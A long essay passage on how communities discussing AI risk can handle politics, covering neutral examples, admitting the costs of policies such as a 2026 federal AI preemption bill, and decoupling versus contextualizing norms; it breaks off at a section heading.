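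Sotala also questioned the accuracy of Miller's claim that the big AI companies want users to form their most significant relationships with AIs, which he thought was unfair to most of them. OpenAI, for example, had seemed surprised by how attached some users were to an older model when it released a less emotional one. After another reader corrected him, Sotala accepted that the description might partly fit Meta as well as Elon Musk's xAI. He suggested that Miller could have told the audience that even liberals worry about what chatbots do to relationships, and that "on this issue, they are with us".

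Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough and that society must morally stigmatise anyone who builds such systems. He regarded much technical safety work as cover for companies still racing ahead. He said that he, too, wanted to keep AI safety from becoming a left-wing or right-wing cause, and that the way to do so was with arguments suited to each group. He would talk to conservatives about work and marriage, and to liberals about the wealth gap between AI trillionaires and the unemployed.

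This is a good defence of the part of the speech that Sotala had already accepted. A speaker can choose concerns that matter to his audience without insulting anybody. Mentioning work and marriage was necessary because the argument was about what conservatives stand to lose, but most of the remarks about liberals were unnecessary. Miller could have warned parents that a few companies would choose the values their children's tutors teach and that parents would have no say, which would worry conservatives and socialists equally.

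Stigma does not justify the remarks either. If building superintelligence is wrong because it could kill everyone, the builder's religion and voting record are irrelevant. A listener who turns against AI because liberals make it has no reason to object when conservatives do. Miller was consistent about this. According to an article in The Verge, excerpted on LessWrong as *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* (2025), he also berated an executive of the software company Palantir who had come to the conference to praise technology founders.

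The best defense of Miller's remarks is that he was also warning conservatives that an industry then courting the administration did not share their values. He could not have done that without discussing the industry's politics. But the danger of the technology doesn't depend on whether conservatives should trust the industry.

Miller reported good questions from the audience and a lot of interest from conservative media. Nobody seems to have measured whether the speech changed minds on the right or lost support on the left. A speech that flatters one political camp by disparaging another is likely to reach both. Miller's was available on video, and he posted the full text on two forums with many liberal readers.

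### How the advice became a slogan

Sotala's complaint was close to Yudkowsky's original advice, but many people on LessWrong knew a much cruder version of it. Raemon thinks an idea shrinks to about five words as it spreads through a large group. Not everyone read the essay, and those who did forgot the details and told their friends "politics is the mind-killer". Some friends heard only that politics was bad, and the site ended up with a vague norm against discussing it at all. Raemon wasn't sure whether that norm had been good or bad, and was content with the rule that allows political posts but keeps them off the front page.

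One reader suggested that the slogan had spread partly out of politeness, because it is less awkward to tell someone that politics makes everybody stupid than to tell him that he can't yet discuss it sensibly. The reader suspected that members had therefore paid less attention to who could discuss it well.

Mogilevsky felt that people who quoted even the polite version at her were treating her like "an errant child", though she liked the idea better once she had read the essay. In *Politics is hard mode*, Bensinger proposed replacing the phrase with the one in his title, after the difficulty setting in video games. Unlike being killed, difficulty comes in degrees and varies from person to person. Telling people that they are playing on hard mode is also almost a compliment, while calling their minds killed is an insult. He also hoped that people would more readily admit to struggling with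 a difficult task than to being "mindkilled", a fault they mostly noticed in others.

Scott Alexander thought the new phrase, "hard mode", was far too attractive. He wrote that people naturally respond to hard mode with "Bring it on!", and that driving with your eyes closed is hard mode too. Unlike a player who fails at a video game, who knows it and can choose an easier setting, someone who fails at political argument may go through life believing that everyone else is wrong. Bensinger answered that a warning should persuade people by argument, not by sounding frightening. He wanted a slogan that made sense to newcomers who didn't know the reasoning behind it, because 22% of the LessWrong users in a recent survey had read no more than about a quarter of Yudkowsky's main essays.

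Alexander was right that difficulty attracts some people, and Bensinger was right that the old phrase had become a put-down. But someone writing an AI textbook would not have learned from the old phrase or its replacement to use a café as an example instead of Nixon. Both phrases only describe politics, so listeners have to work out what to do, and the obvious guess is to stop talking about it. Raemon's title is just as short but is an instruction, so it is harder to misremember as a ban.

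### Objections to neutral examples

An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people are more biased about politics than about most things, so politics should be a rich source of examples of bias. This is true, and researchers have relied on it. Kahan and colleagues needed a question about gun control to study partisan reasoning, and one about skin cream for comparison.

Political examples are less useful for teaching people to notice their own bias. Another commenter replied that politics is a rich source of bias in *other* people. He had learned to think critically at law school, from questions such as which exceptions the rule against hearsay evidence should have and whether the use of a company car counts as income. A student who gets the company car question wrong can admit it without letting anyone down. Once she has the habit of thinking critically, she needs to practice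 on political examples too, because skill learned on legal questions like these may not carry over to abortion or immigration. Nobody in the discussion had evidence on how well it carries over.

Other critics doubted that any example is neutral because, as Bensinger had noted, people tend to see the status quo as apolitical. A French-speaking commenter described a teacher who referred to the women in his class by a French word normally used only for female animals. When one of them complained, he told her that this was no place for militant feminism, presumably without seeing his own choice of word as political.

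The advice on examples applies only to material that a writer could replace without changing the subject. It doesn't excuse that teacher, because the student's subject was how he addressed the class. For the same reason, it doesn't stop Mogilevsky from describing what it is like to be a woman at gatherings made up mostly of men, which she said many people would call politics.

Writers can still misjudge what is neutral. In the report that introduced the Quaker and the Republican, Reiter and Criscuolo used another example that they may well have thought harmless. To show how a general rule interacts with one that has exceptions, they wrote that all Quebecois are Canadians, that Canadians are typically native English speakers, and that Quebecois typically are not. They published this from Vancouver in August 1980, three months after a referendum in which about 40% of Quebec's voters had supported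 a mandate to negotiate sovereignty. For many of those voters, whether Quebecois should be Canadians was the most contested political question of the year. A colleague from Montreal might have spotted the problem and suggested writing instead that all penguins are birds, that birds typically fly, and that penguins typically do not.

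## Why policy debates should rarely be one-sided

Some questions about AI are themselves political, such as whether governments should license AI companies, so choosing neutral examples can't keep politics out of them. For these arguments, the second norm is to admit the costs of one's own proposal and the benefits of the other side's.

In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, Yudkowsky argued that the evidence on a simple question of fact should mostly favour one answer, because the facts are either one way or the other. But a policy has many consequences, and there is no reason to expect all of them to be good or all of them to be bad. So if people see only benefits in their own proposal and only harm in their opponents', they have probably stopped judging consequences and started accepting or rejecting arguments according to which side they help.

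### Evidence about facts

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose investigators want to know whether an AI model saw the answers to a test during its training. Their check comes out positive 60% of the time if the model saw the answers and 20% of the time if it didn't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. A negative result has a ratio of 40/80, or 1/2.

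The investigators run ten independent checks. If the model saw the answers, they should expect about six positive results and four negative ones. Multiplying the ratios gives 3⁶ × (1/2)⁴, or about 46, so an investigator who started at even odds would end up about 98% sure that the model saw the answers. If the model didn't see them, they should expect about two positives and eight negatives, which gives 3² × (1/2)⁸, or about 1/28. The same investigator would then be about 97% sure that it hadn't seen them.

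Four of the ten checks pointed the wrong way in the first case, so an honest investigator can find some evidence against a true claim, but she is much less likely to find strong evidence against it. If a result is 100 times as likely when a claim is false as when it is true, it can occur at most 1% of the time when the claim is true, because no probability is greater than 100%. This is what Yudkowsky meant when he wrote that we expect to find strong evidence on only one side. The calculations for the ten checks assume that the checks are independent, so ten newspaper reports of one experiment should count only once.

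Whether AI will cause human extinction in the next fifty years is also a factual question, but the available evidence is weaker than even ten of these checks would provide. A debate on this question can look balanced because the evidence is weak. Weak evidence is a reason to be unsure of the answer, but not to think the truth lies halfway between the speakers.

### The many effects of a policy

Yudkowsky gave no numbers for policies, but a simple model illustrates why few would be one-sided. Suppose a policy has n effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to be good or bad. The chance that all are good is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that all are bad is the same, so the chance that the policy is one-sided is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 50% for two effects, about 3% for six, and about 0.2% for ten.

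A policy's real effects aren't independent. If a licensing agency takes a year to approve each model, the delay will annoy customers, reduce company profits and hold back medical research, so these three harms are closer to one independent effect than to three. Bad drafting can likewise make a law go wrong in several ways.

People also don't propose policies at random, but usually choose ones they expect to work. If each of six effects had an 80% chance of being good, all six would be good about 26% of the time, which is far too often to treat every one-sided case as suspicious. But almost any policy takes money or time from somebody, so at least one cost is nearly certain. The model makes it plausible that most policies have mixed effects, but nobody should take the 3% literally. The model also ignores how large the effects are.

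### The banned-products shop

Yudkowsky's example was Robin Hanson's proposal for shops that could sell products the government bans elsewhere. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments for them, including individual liberty and the career incentives that lead officials to prohibit too much. But he replied that some poor, honest, badly educated mother of five would go into one of these shops, buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis, and die.

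Some people took this as an argument for regulation. Yudkowsky said he was only predicting a consequence, which a sane person should admit whatever they thought of the shops. Supporters could accept that the woman would die and still argue that bans only make products more expensive, that regulators abuse their power, or that her freedom matters more.

Yudkowsky thought people avoid such uncomfortable facts in two ways. They may deny the harm, as when supporters of regulation assume that officials can be trained to always choose wisely and in consumers' interests. Or they may deny that the harm is bad, as when a libertarian says that anyone who ignores a clear warning label deserves what happens. Either way, the policy no longer seems to have a downside. He preferred supporters of the shops to say that the woman's death would be horrible and undeserved, but that the shops should stay open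 because their benefits are greater.

He argued that the woman didn't deserve to die, since people don't choose the intelligence or upbringing that would have protected them. He called the evidence for a large genetic component in intelligence "overwhelming", then added that his point would hold without it because nobody chooses their parents or early schools either. So he could have left the genetics out, as his own advice about examples suggests.

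### One-sided and lopsided

Yudkowsky warned against thinking it wise to compromise evenly between whichever two positions get the most airtime, and wrote that a policy "may legitimately have lopsided costs or benefits". Such a policy has both costs and benefits, but one total is much larger than the other. The debate about it becomes one-sided when people deny that the smaller total exists.

For example, a rule might require a company to get a licence before it releases a very large AI model. The numbers below are all invented, in billions of dollars a year, and based on an assumed $20 trillion of damage from the worst kind of AI accident.

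| Effect of the licensing rule (invented figures) | Supporter's estimate | Opponent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of the worst accident | +40 | +4 |
| Fewer small accidents | +3 | +3 |
| Paperwork and inspectors | −2 | −2 |
| Useful products arrive later | −9 | −9 |
| Small companies leave the market | −4 | −4 |
| Officials make mistakes or favour big companies | −3 | −3 |
| Total | +25 | −11 |

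The supporter accepts all $18 billion of costs in the table and still thinks the rule is clearly right. She believes it would cut the yearly chance of the worst accident from 0.5% to 0.3%, a benefit worth $40 billion (0.2% of $20 trillion). The opponent accepts the same costs but thinks the rule would cut the chance by only 0.02 percentage points, perhaps because companies would train their models abroad.

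They can now see exactly where they disagree. The rule's benefits match its costs if it lowers the yearly chance of the worst accident by 0.075 percentage points, a reduction worth $15 billion. Whether it would is a factual question, and they can look for evidence, such as how many companies moved abroad after similar rules in other industries. If the supporter had insisted that licensing delays nobody, they might have spent the evening arguing about delays, even though conceding the full $9 billion would not have changed her conclusion.

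A table like this leaves out a good deal. Some people will object to putting any price on human extinction, and others care about who pays as well as how much. Both groups can still admit that a policy has drawbacks. Someone who thinks no amount of money could justify a risk of extinction can acknowledge that a licensing rule would put some small companies out of business.

### Believing in the risk without supporting the rule

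A supporter and an opponent of AI licensing could both believe that AI might kill everyone. People often forget this when they speak in public. At the Munk Debate on AI in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defended the statement that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Although the statement was a factual claim that mentioned no law, all four speakers and the moderator kept changing the subject to which policies would be good or bad.

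LeCun suggested that there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. These positions are closer than they sound. A visitor to a modern city can say that fire isn't much of a danger because fires rarely spread, but the fire chief has to take the danger seriously because her work is part of the reason they don't. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. That argument about priorities holds only if the risk of extinction is already known to be tiny, which was the question under debate.

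One writer on AI safety who sided with Tegmark and Bengio put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years at over 10%, but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new models. He compared this to thinking alcoholism is a big problem but not wanting to bring back Prohibition. Conversely, someone who thinks extinction by AI is absurd may reasonably want companies to report accidents because she worries about fraud or hacking.

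If people assume that anyone who believes in the risk must support a ban, those who dislike the ban have a reason to reject the evidence of risk. Those who want the ban have a similar reason to exaggerate it. Treating the risk and the ban as separate questions removes both incentives and lets people who disagree about the risk look for rules they can all support.

### The Great American AI Act

Campaigners had a good chance to follow this norm in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered national safety rules in exchange for preemption, meaning federal law would override certain state laws.

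According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the safety rules would require the largest AI developers to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether their precautions were adequate. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people sell and use AI, and general laws on matters such as civil rights would apply.

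*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives much of the best case for the federal rules. Illinois had recently passed a law requiring audits of large AI developers, but each company would choose and pay its own auditor, and no state agency had explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by giving them the least trouble. Under the draft, a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could license auditors, revoke their licences and set rules on conflicts of interest. California already required companies to publish safety plans, but Bullock points out that a vague plan could comply, and cites xAI's as an example. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard.

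He also argues that only the federal government could handle a serious national emergency involving AI, and that it needs years to build the necessary expertise. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the center, which was getting $15 million. State attorneys general could help enforce the rules, so enforcement would not depend entirely on Washington if the administration there was lax. The override would expire after three years, forcing Congress to reconsider it.

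Industry has its own reason to want a national standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said at a panel that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most and might lead some services to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The best case against the draft begins with the difficulty of separating an AI model's development from its use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that only developers control how a model is trained and hold the records of its training. If a hiring program rejects disabled applicants because of how its model was trained, a state may have to regulate the developer to prevent this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes that many state laws do not neatly separate the two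 stages. A law on chatbots, for example, might require a company to train its model differently before release.

Judges would have to decide which of these laws survived, and they would have no firm precedent because, as Bullock notes, no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state protections struck down in court. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later told Keith's panel that three years is a very long time in AI.

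Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but concluded that its broad preemption of state law made it "net-negative as written". He would have accepted a narrower trade in which the federal safety rules replaced only the equivalent state ones. Readers who disagree with his overall judgment can still use his list of benefits and drawbacks.

Many campaigners were less candid. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) describes the federal framework as having "no substantive requirements for model safety". ARI could defend this wording, because the draft is unclear about what happens if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate, a gap that Bullock also criticises. But its briefing mentions the state auditing laws that the draft would override without mentioning the federal audits that would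 replace them. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who liked the draft and so is not a neutral witness, describes an ARI advertising campaign against Trahan that also left out the safety rules and tried to link preemption to murders and school shootings. He writes that one advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Supporters played down the draft's drawbacks too. Trahan's office listed the main safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize", and listed only two lesser California laws as ones it would preempt. But federal rules would replace all three safety laws, and the states could not strengthen them for three years. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Erin Houchin as saying that fifty different sets of state laws would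 leave America behind China "while doing little to improve consumer protections". If that were true, consumers would lose almost nothing through preemption.

Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't imagine a politician openly accepting a drawback for the sake of a larger benefit. Trahan came fairly close to doing so in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said she had spent years fighting for the kind of state laws her critics feared losing, and that she would override them only in return for "the strongest possible federal standard". Without that standard, she said, preemption would just be a moratorium on state laws.

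The terms have since changed. In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers only in the areas it covers, namely transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. This is close to the trade Bullock had wanted. In November Trahan published a summary of a further revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month.

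That revision would remove most of the downside that worried ARI, but companies would no longer get a single set of national rules, which was their main reason to accept the deal. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

### Making speakers state the other case

ARI had little reason to advertise the draft's benefits, and Houchin had little reason to dwell on its costs. Speakers in an ordinary public debate have the same incentives. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now hosts discussions of technology and its risks, has tried a format she calls an "anti-debate". Her guests were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects very powerful AI soon, and Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House. She asked them whether it was time for the government to regulate advanced AI or better to leave it to "the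 market and tech CEOs".

The two debaters began with a conventional debate. Each then had to steelman the other's view (state it in its strongest form) and red-team his own (attack it as an opponent would). Finally, they looked for a position that combined their views, or for a new solution.

If the two sides on the Great American AI Act had used this format, an ARI speaker would have had to explain why auditors in Illinois might become too friendly with their customers. Someone from Trahan's office would have had to describe how a company might persuade a judge to strike down a chatbot law. Each would have had to understand the other's case well enough to present it, and the audience would have heard the costs and benefits from people with no reason to exaggerate them.

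A speaker can still misstate the other side's case, by accident or on purpose, so the opponent should have a chance to say whether the summary was fair. The choice of question also matters. Boeree's question suggested a choice between regulation and leaving everything to chief executives, but most proposals, including the Great American AI Act, combine government rules with considerable freedom for companies. Boeree described the format as experimental and asked viewers how to improve it.

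### Selected policies and false balance

One objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that the policies people debate are a selected sample. Hardly anyone campaigns for a policy with no benefits, and legislatures pass many uncontroversial bills with little discussion. The coin-toss model treats policies as if they were drawn at random, so it is of little use for understanding the ones people argue over.

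This selection supports the norm better than the model did. Few people would bother to organise against a proposal that helped everybody and had no downsides, so serious opposition usually means that somebody expects to lose. But sometimes a party opposes a proposal only because its rivals made it. People may then fight bitterly over a policy with almost no downsides, and an honest account of that policy would look one-sided. This could happen more often as parties take up AI. A one-sided case is a reason to look for missing downsides, but it doesn't prove that anyone has hidden them.

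Critics also worry that a habit of seeing merit on both sides leads to false balance, in which people treat a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. The tobacco industry relied on this, and one executive summarized the strategy in a 1969 memo as "Doubt is our product." In January 1954, American cigarette companies published a newspaper advertisement, the "Frank Statement", which said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and they set up a committee to sponsor research. For years afterwards, reporters who wanted to be fair could quote the industry's experts alongside doctors, and readers could easily conclude that scientists were evenly divided.

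Yudkowsky's distinction between facts and policies resolves most of this worry. Whether smoking causes lung cancer is a factual question, and once there was strong evidence that it does, reporters had no duty to give the other side equal weight. Whether to tax cigarettes is a policy question, and someone who supports the tax can admit that it takes a larger share of income from poor smokers than from rich ones, and that some people enjoy smoking and know the danger, without pretending that the link with cancer is in doubt.

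The comparison with smoking is less useful for AI risk. Some people who dismiss the risk, and some who worry about it, think that giving the other side equal time is false balance. Doctors could point to large studies of smokers who had fallen ill, but neither side in the AI dispute has comparable evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Reporters can reasonably describe the size of the risk as uncertain while still correcting mistakes about what current systems have done.

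Opponents can also exploit concessions. If only one side admits costs, listeners who merely count the admissions will favour the other side. An opponent of the invented licensing rule could quote its supporter as saying that it would cost $18 billion a year and leave out the $43 billion of benefits. The supporter can make this harder by always giving both figures in the same sentence.

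## Decoupling: judging a claim apart from its implications

A supporter of a licensing law might admit that it will cost $18 billion a year. If listeners take this as a sign that she is wavering, or as help for her opponents, rather than as a statement about costs, she would have been better off keeping quiet. The norm of decoupling should protect her, because it lets her ask listeners to judge only whether her claim is true.

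"Decoupling" has had three meanings. The psychologist Keith Stanovich used it for a mental ability, the Swedish blogger John Nerst for a style of arguing, and the LessWrong member Chris Leong for a norm that a group can adopt. Someone can have the ability and decline to use it because she thinks it's the wrong moment, and a group can adopt the norm even if its members find it hard to keep. People who confuse these meanings may wrongly conclude that anyone who objects to a decoupled statement isn't clever enough to follow it.

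### A mental ability

In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich describes cognitive decoupling as the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's picture of the real world. He refers to the psychologist Alan Leslie's account of pretend play. A child who holds a banana to her ear and talks to her grandmother needs a pretend banana in her mind, which can be a telephone while the real one stays a fruit. Without it, she might conclude from the game that telephones are edible. Adults do much the same when they think through a plan before acting on it. Stanovich says this takes a lot of mental effort, and he suspects that tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) mainly measure how well people can sustain it.

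Psychologists often study the ability with syllogisms whose conclusions clash with what people believe:

- No nutritious things are cheap.
- Some vitamin tablets are cheap.
- Therefore, some vitamin tablets are not nutritious.

This argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If nothing nutritious is cheap, then the cheap tablets aren't nutritious. People are tempted to reject the argument because they think vitamin tablets are nutritious, or because they know that some nutritious foods, such as lentils, are cheap. They can also make the opposite mistake and accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true. For example, "All mammals breathe air, and all dogs breathe air, so all dogs are mammals" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. If we replace dogs with lizards, the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false.

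Belief bias is judging an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. In Stanovich's tests, people with higher cognitive ability were better at avoiding it, with a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.55, which is fairly strong for a psychological measure. But people who avoid belief bias can still show myside bias, which *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, by Stanovich, West and Toplak, found to be almost unrelated to intelligence. In a syllogism test, the experimenter tells people to assume the premises and ignore everything else, but in a political argument they have to want to do so without being told.

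### A style of arguing

Nerst applied the idea in 2018 to a quarrel between Sam Harris, a writer and podcast host who trained as a scientist, and Ezra Klein, a political journalist at Vox. Harris had interviewed Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* includes a chapter on differences in average IQ scores between racial groups, and Vox had criticized Harris for the interview. According to Quillette's *In-Groups, Out-Groups, and the IDW*, the two men argued for about a year, in tweets, a dozen emails and a two-hour podcast. But neither would take a position on whether genes explained any of the difference in average IQ scores between black and white Americans. They agreed that nobody should silence Murray, and Harris said he wasn't advocating Murray's social policies.

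Nerst concluded that Harris thought they were discussing science, where the only issue was whether Murray had reported the research correctly, while Klein thought they were discussing politics. Falkovich (2018), in *The Context is Conflict*, sorts Klein's objections by the kind of context they bring in. Klein objected that people had used the belief in question to justify slavery, that white Americans would seem less responsible for correcting inequality if it were true, and that Murray was using it to support cuts in welfare. He also objected that two white men discussing it on a podcast were repeating something common in American history, even if they thought it took courage.

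According to Nerst, people who argue as Klein did tend to think that someone who sets the implications aside lacks empathy for those they threaten, while people who argue as Harris did tend to think that someone who insists the implications can't be set aside is biased and muddled. Each man could therefore conclude that the other was arguing in bad faith.

In the podcast, Harris said that he knew he was not thinking tribally. Klein answered that they disagreed about precisely this, because Harris saw his own treatment in Murray's. Klein had a point, since people who feel that critics treat them unfairly can form a tribe too. Falkovich, who sides with the decouplers, accepts that disliking tribal thinking doesn't make anyone immune to it. He also quotes the blogger Sarah Constantin, who had speculated about a "cognitive decoupling elite" of mathematically educated people and expected them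 to be as dogmatic as everyone else.

Nerst at first called decoupling a skill that other people lacked, but later revised this. The mistake was easy to make because he had borrowed the term from research on ability. Klein could presumably have solved the vitamin syllogism, but he chose not to treat the conversation as a syllogism.

### A norm for a conversation

Leong (2018), in *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, turned Nerst's two styles into rules about what people may expect of one another. Under decoupling norms, a speaker is entitled to have the truth of a claim considered on its merits, and need not answer worries about its broader context or implications. If someone keeps raising these worries after a firm request to stop, others will suspect careless reasoning or an attempt to change the subject. Under contextualizing norms, a responsible speaker considers certain implications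 before deciding what to say. If a speaker ignores them, others will suspect that he is unaware, uncaring or evasive. Leong describes the two sets of norms as ends of a spectrum.

His example is a made-up statistic that people born in even-numbered years commit murder at twice the rate of the general population. (The 2018 version was about people with blue eyes.) He can't mean the current wording literally, because about half of all people are born in even-numbered years, and they would have to commit every murder. The example works if they instead commit murder at twice the rate of people born in odd-numbered years. The question is whether a speaker may simply state this or must add a disclaimer.

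A decoupler would say that adults in a free society should be able to state a fact without adding a disclaimer every time. Requiring disclaimers will make it harder for people to speak frankly, and those who police the disclaimers may soon want to ban the fact as well. Science has improved both living standards and morals, and it depends on people being able to report what they find. In this case, somebody had to mention that even-numbered years produce more murderers before anyone could investigate why.

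A contextualizer would worry about what listeners will do with the fact. Landlords, for example, might start asking applicants for their year of birth. Suppose there are 5 murders a year for every 100,000 people. The rate would then be about 6.7 for people with even birth years and 3.3 for the rest. Even if every murder had a different culprit, more than 99,990 of every 100,000 people with even birth years would kill nobody that year. A landlord who rejected an applicant for having an even birth year would be acting on a difference of about 3 in 100,000. The contextualizer wants the speaker to take a little care with a few charged subjects, and perhaps to add one sentence that makes it harder for malicious people to misuse the figure, neither of which requires saying anything false.

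Both arguments are reasonable, and which one matters more depends largely on the audience. Criminologists at a conference already know that murder is rare, so the disclaimer would waste their time. Viewers of the evening news may not know it, and some of them are landlords who could act on the claim when choosing tenants.

Leong warns against applying either norm rigidly. People can destroy a group's reputation with true statements, for example by publicizing every crime its members commit. He thinks it would be "shockingly naive" for members of that group to check only whether each report was accurate. But anybody can dismiss a claim by saying that it serves a neoliberal, Marxist or far-right agenda, and someone who gets used to doing this never has to consider an unwelcome argument again. Leong gives no rule for deciding when a subject is too charged for plain speaking and says the decision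 takes wisdom. In the version he posted to the EA Forum in September 2025, he adds that society still needs some places for decoupled reasoning.

### Which context is relevant?

The strongest objection to Leong's pair of norms came from another LessWrong member, Zack Davis. Davis (2019) argues in *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary* that everyone takes context into account and that the real disputes are about which context is relevant.

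Davis relies on the philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of implicature, which explains how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker will tell them as much as they need to know. If a guest asks where the washing machine is and the host says "by the stairs", the guest will assume that it works. If the host knew it was broken, the host has misled the guest with a true answer, and even a keen decoupler would be annoyed.

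Davis then uses Leong's original statistic in two conversations. In one, Della is excited about a third date with a blue-eyed man, and her Aunt Judith warns her that blue-eyed people commit twice as many murders. Davis guesses that this raises Della's risk from one in a million to one in 500,000. Della has also met him twice, which tells her far more about him than his eye colour does. Judith is wrong to bring it up, but only because the danger is too small to be worth mentioning. In the other conversation, a film-maker is interviewing murderers in prison, and someone asks why so many of them have blue eyes. It would be hard to answer that question without the statistic.

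Davis worries that talk of "contextualizing norms" gives people a respectable way to derail any discussion they dislike, by demanding disclaimer after disclaimer without having to show that any of them matters. A LessWrong commenter who had written a reply to Leong's post, probably Davis, said he had basically only seen the idea used for stonewalling. Another member had seen people stonewall this way, but never by naming the norm.

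Nerst's later work somewhat supports this worry. In *Erisology with John Nerst* (Jarvis, 2021), he says that most statements are more ambiguous than they seem, and that people resolve the ambiguity in whichever way helps their own side. He thinks this is neither deliberate nor quite accidental. The convenient reading occurs to them first, much as a chess master notices only good moves. If he is right, someone who already dislikes a speaker will find the threatening implications of the speaker's words relevant, and will sincerely think that anybody would.

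If Davis is right, the distinction is smaller than Leong claimed, but it doesn't disappear. In both of Davis's conversations, the relevant context is what the listener needs to understand the facts. He says much less about harm to other people. Suppose a journalist reports the birth-year figure accurately and explains how rare murder is, so that no reader is misled, but some landlords use the figure anyway. Davis and a contextualizer could agree about what the article conveyed and still disagree about whether the journalist is responsible for what the landlords do. They might also disagree about what an objector must show once a speaker has explicitly asked to set an implication aside. A decoupling norm would require the objector to show that the implication affects whether the claim is true, while under a contextualizing norm it would be enough to show that the claim will foreseeably do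 harm.

The objector can do what Davis wants by saying which implication she has in mind and why it matters. She could say "Landlords will read this," which the journalist can answer, instead of "You have to consider the context," which could be said about anything.

### Is decoupling more rational?

Decoupling can lead to wrong answers as well as bad manners, though most people who write about it are good at it and tend to assume it is the better way to think.

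A blogger who prizes decoupling gives the example of laws on assisted dying. If people's preferences stay the same, offering them one more option can't make them worse off, because they will take it only if they prefer it to the others. The decoupler therefore compares two worlds that differ only in the law and concludes that the one with the option is better. But in a democracy the law changes only after a campaign that also changes how people think about dying, and the comparison leaves this out. The blogger thinks this change in attitudes could easily outweigh the effect of the law, though he doesn't say whether it would be for better or worse.

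The decoupler in his example gets the estimate wrong because she holds constant something that the policy will change, so his criticism is about accuracy rather than tact. Many people who object that a law "sends a message" may be making the same point less precisely. The blogger still thinks decoupling is right far more often than not.

Brown, who writes for an Oxford blog on practical ethics, defends contextualizers more broadly in *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality*. Brown thinks they are often responding to higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable other evidence is. Suppose a clinical trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a reader learns that the drug's manufacturer paid for the trial. The data haven't changed, but she can reasonably trust them less.

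Suppose a trial succeeds 80% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the manufacturer publishes the result either way, a reported success is 8 times as likely if the drug works, and a reader who started at even odds should become about 89% confident that it does. If the manufacturer instead runs a second trial whenever the first one fails, and publishes only successes, it will have a success to publish 96% of the time if the drug works and 19% of the time if it doesn't. A reported success is then only about 5 times as likely if the drug works, and the reader should be about 83% confident. She should therefore take into account who paid for the trial, but still count the result as evidence.

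Higher-order evidence matters most when listeners can't check a claim. Readers can check each step of a mathematical proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. When an AI company says its own tests found a new model safe, outsiders usually have to take the company's word for it, so its interest in selling the model is relevant to whether they should believe it. Decoupling therefore works better for arguments than for testimony, and debates about AI risk contain a lot of both.

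Context also affects what a speaker means. Brown imagines a member of the Taliban saying that it is perfectly acceptable for women to stay at home and not seek paid work. Most people would rightly understand this very differently from the same sentence spoken by a lifelong campaigner for women's rights.

Philosophers have a way to cancel such meanings. They might say that nobody should kill healthy people for their organs before asking whether choosing people to kill by lottery would save lives. Brown, like Nerst and the journalist Tom Chivers, calls this a "magic ritual" that separates an idea from its usual implications. In February 2020 the biologist Richard Dawkins tried something similar on Twitter. He wrote that it was one thing to deplore eugenics on moral grounds and another to conclude that it wouldn't work. This caused an uproar, and Chivers had to explain that "eugenics is possible"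 doesn't mean "eugenics is good". Brown concludes that such rituals may have "only local power". They work in a philosophy seminar because everyone there already knows what they mean.

### Why policy audiences hear support for action

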